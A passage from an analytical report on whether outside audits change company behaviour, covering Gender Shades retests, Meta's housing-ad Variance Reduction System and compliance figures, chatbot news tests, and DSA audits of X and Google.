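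Amazon and Kairos were imperfect comparisons for the companies named in Gender Shades. The researchers chose Amazon after learning that police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades, so Kairos already knew about the problem and had a reason to fix it. The 5.5-point difference between Kairos and IBM in the retest is also small enough to be due to chance. Among the named companies, only Microsoft and Face++ clearly did better than both Amazon and Kairos.

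The timing doesn't clearly show whether the audit prompted the updates. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. Nine weeks is quick for gathering new photographs, retraining a model and releasing it, so IBM may have started before the notice. But IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates. They might have done that to look responsive, but it is some evidence that the audit influenced what they worked on.

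The companies could also have improved on this benchmark without improving as much elsewhere. The researchers had not given them the photographs, but the paper contained enough information to rebuild the collection. IBM did so and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17.0% in the retest. Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring, because IBM counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. A retest with photographs of different people would have shown whether the software had also improved on faces outside the benchmark.

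There is separate evidence that fixing one task doesn't fix others. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 facial recognition algorithms, including on whether they could tell if two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Gender Shades had not tested for false matches, which can get an innocent person arrested.

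The audit probably sped up the improvement, or at least directed it towards the people the products served worst. But the audit named only three companies, and there are no earlier figures for the other two, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement of 17.7 to 30.4 points it caused.

### Facebook's advertising system, from audits to a settlement

Facebook's owner, Meta, changed its advertising system over several years, under pressure from journalists, researchers, campaign groups and governments.

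In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that advertisers on Facebook could exclude people by race. In 2019 Facebook settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, and agreed to restrict how advertisers could target housing, job and credit ads. Researchers then audited Facebook's "Special Ad Audience" tool, which found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. According to Imana and colleagues, the audit showed that bias persisted despite the settlement. The paired-ad experiments described earlier also showed that Facebook's delivery of ads could be skewed even when advertisers targeted everyone equally.

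The US government sued Meta in June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, Meta had to stop using the Special Ad Audience tool for housing ads and build a system to reduce disparities in who saw them. It also paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum but trivial for a company of its size. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing.

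Outside audits had made the problem public, but the US housing department had also investigated before the lawsuit. The settlement therefore doesn't show what the audits would have achieved alone, though the years before it give some idea. Facebook had known about published evidence of skewed delivery since 2019, yet Imana and colleagues still found skewed job ads in 2021.

### How the new system works

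Meta calls it the Variance Reduction System. When Facebook has space for an ad, it chooses among the competing ads by calculating a value for each:

value = advertiser's bid × predicted chance that the user responds + quality score

The new system checks from time to time who has seen a housing ad. If one group has seen too little of it, the system can raise the bid for users likely to rebalance the audience, or lower it for others. Meta knows most users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from surnames and postcodes.

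An ad's "variance" measures how far its audience is from balance:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |group's share of this ad's views − group's share of all ad views by the target audience|

Suppose Black users account for 20% of all ad views by the target audience and white users for 60%. One ad gets 30% of its views from Black users and 50% from white users, and the other groups' shares match. The variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10 percentage points. This is the share of the ad's views that would have to move from Black users to white users to match the shares for all ads.

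The settlement sets targets for the percentage of housing ads with a variance of at most 10 points and the percentage with a variance of at most 5. Guidehouse, an outside consulting firm, checks the figures every four months. The table combines Guidehouse's *Meta VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) with one of its earlier reports, and covers ads with at least 300 views.

| Measure | Full target | Ads that met it, earlier report (2023) | Ads that met it, May–August 2024 |
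|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10 points | 90.2% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Sex, within 5 points | 78.3% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, within 10 points | 80.1% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, within 5 points | 56.8% | 57.6% | 64.0% |

At the time of the earlier report, Meta only had to meet lower targets, such as 74.0% for race within 10 points. According to Guidehouse, it narrowly met the full race target in the last four months of 2023, when the full targets applied, with 81.3%. The results for race then improved, while those for sex hardly changed.

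These figures show compliance, but they can't show how much the system changed, because the reports begin after Meta launched it. They also depend on Meta's data. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and got exactly the same percentages. It also tested the calculation method on artificial data, which is a stronger check than repeating the arithmetic. But it ran no ads of its own, so it had limited means of detecting errors in Meta's totals. Meta proposed Guidehouse for the job and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent.

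The targets also have a loophole. Every ad counts equally, so Meta could meet the 10-point target for race while leaving the largest 19% of ads unbalanced. Imana and colleagues estimated from data on political ads that the largest 19% would receive about 79% of all views. They don't report that Meta used this loophole, but a reviewer could check by comparing the sizes of the ads that met the target with those of the ads that didn't.

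### A test with the system on and off

Imana and colleagues could not go back to 2022 to take a "before" measurement, so they compared ads with the system on and off. The system switches on when an advertiser labels an ad as a housing ad, so the researchers took ads for other things, such as golf, a hair product and two universities, and ran each one with and without the label. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure race and half to measure sex, and spent $20 on each ad.

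The system reduced the variance for race from above 10 points to below 10 in all 18 pairs, and to below 5 in 15 of them. It made less difference for sex, because the variance was already below 5 points in 15 of the 18 pairs.

The size of this improvement is uncertain because the researchers didn't know what Meta considered a balanced audience. They estimated it by averaging the results of the ads that had the system switched on, and those ads were bound to be fairly close to their own average. The raw figures are more convincing. Black users accounted for 60–65% of views of the hair product ad without the system and 43–44% with it, although the researchers uploaded the same audience both times, half Black and half white.

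The system that produced the improvement also made ads reach 9.8% fewer people on average and raised the amount advertisers paid for each person reached by 12.0%.

Meta had meanwhile extended the system to job and credit ads. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) had announced the plan, and the settlement didn't require it. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, Black users accounted for 55–60% of its views:

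| Label on the same ad | Views by Black users | Binding target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60–65% | No |
| Job or credit | 55–60% | No |
| Housing | 43–44% | Yes |

This is unusually good evidence that a legal target matters, because the company, the ad and the technology were the same under each label. But the test was small, with one kind of ad and three audiences per label, and the ad was not for a job or a loan. Meta might also have had technical reasons to adjust the system differently for jobs and credit. A larger test with real vacancies would be worth the modest cost.

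### Whether the skew is gone

The Justice Department said in January 2023 that a court would oversee Meta's compliance until 27 June 2026. The department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by the reviewer, the latest from 2024. Corpus and Koenecke described the system as still in use in May 2026. If the oversight ended on schedule, Meta can now decide for itself whether to keep the system and whether to publish any results.

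Auditors have kept finding skewed delivery in areas the settlement doesn't cover, such as education ads. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta over the racial skew in college ads that Imana and colleagues had reported the year before. A court in Washington, DC, refused to dismiss the case that July, according to *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*, an announcement by the Washington Lawyers' Committee, which represents the group. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, notes that the court called the alleged conduct "archetypal" discrimination. At that stage a court decides only whether the conduct would be unlawful if the allegations were true, so the ruling didn't establish that Meta had discriminated.

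Global Witness's tests of job ads on Facebook led to complaints in the Netherlands and France. The Dutch human rights institute ruled in February 2025 that Meta had failed to show its algorithm did not discriminate by sex, and said Facebook must revise it, according to KVIA, a US television station. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that the French rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion in October. According to LexisNexis, the watchdog gave Meta three months to explain what it would do, and Meta replied that it disagreed and was "assessing our options".

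Meta had by then built a system to reduce this kind of skew in the United States, so its objection in France was probably not that the task was technically impossible.

### Repeated tests of chatbots

Trends are harder to measure for chatbots because both the product and the right answers keep changing. An auditor who repeats last year's questions about the news is testing old news, which chatbots handle better. If she writes new questions, they may be easier or harder than the old ones.

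Easier questions may explain part of the improvement between the BBC's two rounds. NewsGuard, by contrast, found that leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of its tests in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. The chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time in 2024 but always answered in 2025, and the share of claims they debunked also rose, from 51% to 65%. The companies had evidently made their chatbots more willing to discuss the news, which increased both correct and false answers.

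Neither trend shows that companies responded to an audit. The companies released new models throughout for commercial reasons, and all the leading ones were being tested, so there was no unaudited group for comparison.

In Gao and colleagues' bias test, the oldest model favoured white names, while many newer ones favoured Black names. If developers were reacting to earlier audits, they reversed the bias in many models instead of removing it.

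The copyright tests offer a cleaner before-and-after comparison, though on a small scale. Ahmed and colleagues' extraction method still worked on some systems 90 days after they warned the developers. Private notice with a deadline preceded large improvements in Gender Shades, but in this case it didn't lead every company to fix the problem.

An auditor who wants to measure a trend could keep part of her test secret and unchanged, use new questions for the rest, and report the two sets of results separately. For facts that don't change, such as who won a past election, the secret questions would allow a fair comparison over time, as long as she sent them through a channel the company couldn't learn from.

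### What platforms did with recommendations under the DSA

DSA audits should produce better evidence than voluntary audits, since the same duties apply every year and platforms have to answer each recommendation in writing. However, the platform X shows how a company can avoid addressing the substance of the recommendations.

X's first auditor was FTI Consulting, the firm that later criticised Pornhub. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed the first 19 audits and found that only X's contained negative conclusions about how a platform assessed and reduced systemic risks. FTI said, for example, that X had not properly examined how its recommendations and advertising affected those risks. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but couldn't produce it for the auditor.

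X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It argued that the European Commission was already investigating the same matters and might reach a different view. X then hired another auditor, BDO.

BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, not to give an opinion on a duty the Commission is investigating. BDO withheld its opinion on ten provisions, including those on systemic risk and researchers' access to public data. X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2025) therefore has no recommendations to respond to. It contains ten entries marked "positive with comments", all on duties that had not come up that year, and each records that the auditor made no recommendation.

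An auditor can state what she saw, as FTI had done, and let the Commission disagree. There is a reasonable argument for withholding an opinion, since the Commission may hold evidence that the auditor hasn't seen, but Albert suspects that auditors are mainly worried about liability. Among the 19 services, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors by the second round. X was entitled to change, and some laws require companies to do so from time to time, but it moved from the most critical auditor to one that it could predict would give no opinion on these duties.

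This also affects the overall statistics. KPMG (2026), which itself audits platforms under the DSA, calculated that positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% between the first two rounds and that negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. It described this as a steady improvement, while noting that the Commission's investigations limited the overall conclusions. In both years, the positive, partly positive and negative shares add up to 100%, so they appear to leave out duties on which the auditor gave no opinion. Suppose auditors reach 100 conclusions, 11 of them negative, and the next year decline to give an opinion on five of those 11:

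| | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year (100 conclusions) | 72% | 17% | 11% |
| Second year (95 conclusions) | 76% | 18% | 6% |

The negative share has almost halved even though no platform has changed anything. The real figures may also include genuine improvements, but the percentages can't separate those from a drop that occurs without any change by the platforms.

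Counting recommendations is no better. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) responds to recommendations on at least eight provisions, including how it explains its recommendation systems and assesses systemic risks. X had none to answer, but the difference reflects how much each company's auditor said, and Google is not obviously less compliant than X.

Many recommendations in the first round would have been easy to carry out without making anyone safer. Before launching a feature that could have a critical impact, a platform must assess its risks. Albert found that auditors of at least three services recommended clearer internal policies on when to do such an assessment. In these three recommendations, the auditors did not name any feature that should have been assessed. A platform could write the policy, report the recommendation as done, and launch the same features as before.

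When a platform publishes its report, nobody outside the company has to confirm that it did what the report promises. BDO (2025) states that it did not examine X's report. The next year's auditor can check whether the platform kept its promises, which is a good reason for regulators to look closely when a platform replaces a critical auditor.

### Disputing the results, closing the tools, withdrawing the product

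Companies often respond to an audit by disputing its method, sometimes with good reason. Anthropic was right that a developer interface can differ from a consumer chatbot, and IBM's 99% confidence threshold would be a sensible way to score its software if customers used the same threshold. A company that is serious about such an objection can publish its own results under the conditions it prefers, with enough detail for others to repeat them. IBM at least gave a figure that others could compare with the retest.

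Other companies have made later audits harder. Meta closed CrowdTangle, X ended academics' free access to its data and sued a non-profit that had criticised it, and Facebook threatened AlgorithmWatch. The companies may have had other motives, such as saving money or protecting users' privacy, but a researcher who measured a problem before losing access to the data can't measure it again to see whether the company has changed.

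A company can also withdraw the product. In June 2020, after mass protests over racism and policing in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market. Amazon suspended police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress passed a law. Gender Shades had supplied campaigners with evidence for two years, but the timing suggests the protests were the immediate cause.

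HireVue dropped facial analysis at about the time its audit came out, and TikTok withdrew a rewards programme from the EU after failing to assess its risks in advance. Meta stopped accepting political ads in the EU in October 2025, blaming "unworkable requirements" in a new political advertising law. No audit prompted Meta's decision, but it shows that a company may prefer giving up a business to explaining it in detail.

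Withdrawing a product may be the best outcome if it was harmful and nobody needed it. People wrongly matched by police software gain more from its removal than from a lower error rate. But if customers move to a competitor that no one has audited, those people may be worse off. When IBM left the facial recognition market in 2020, Amazon's product had done worse than IBM's in the only test that covered both.

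Even a sincere fix can cause new harm. After Gender Shades, IBM assembled a more diverse collection of faces from photographs on Flickr. The people in the photographs had not agreed to help train facial recognition.

### What accompanied the audit

The table sets the main cases beside the pressure that came with each audit.

| Case | Pressure besides the audit itself | What the company did | Measured result |
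|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades | Private notice, then publicity that named competitors | All three released new versions | Large falls in error |
| Meta's housing ads | Lawsuit, binding targets, court oversight | Built a new system | Much less skew by race, fewer people reached |
| Meta's US job and credit ads | Publicity, and a settlement that covered only housing | Extended the system voluntarily | Still skewed in one small test |
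| Meta's job ads in France | Ruling by a rights watchdog | Rejected the ruling | No retest |
| X's systemic risks | Legal duty to respond, open investigation | Refused the recommendations and changed auditor | None |
| Extraction of books | Private notice with a 90-day deadline | Varied | Method still worked on some systems |

A legal duty to have an audit, or to answer one, did not guarantee change. X was required to respond and did so by refusing, and New York's hiring law lets an employer publish a bad result and change nothing. The strongest legal pressure in the table was on Meta, which had to meet a numerical target that a court could enforce. The size of the fine seems to have mattered little, since Meta's penalty was tiny. After a much larger fine, X promised researchers better access, but it has until January 2027 to provide it.

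Gender Shades shows that companies sometimes change without being forced to. It may have been an easy case, because the companies marketed their products on accuracy, customers could compare them, and the fix improved the product for everyone. Meta's fix made ads more expensive, so it had less reason to act voluntarily.

These explanations fit the six cases, but many others could too. Lawyers are more likely to sue when an audit has found a serious problem that the company can solve, so lawsuits may accompany change without causing all of it. People also write more about the audits that worked. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) summarises a review by Birhane and others as finding that audits outside academia often lead to significant sanctions and changes. Its example is a fine that the UK's data protection regulator imposed on TikTok over children's data. Academics and journalists can't fine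 companies, so this example is poor evidence of what their audits can achieve. The review, *AI auditing* (2024), calls for more research on how the design of an audit affects accountability.

A regulator could get much better evidence from an experiment in which auditors test 40 hiring tools, publish the results for 20 of them chosen at random, and retest all 40 a year later. Random selection would make the two groups similar at the start, so a larger improvement among the published 20 would be good evidence that publicity works. The drawback is that the regulator would know for a year that some of the other 20 tools were treating applicants unfairly. It could limit the harm by telling those vendors privately, but the experiment would then measure only what publicity adds to a private warning.
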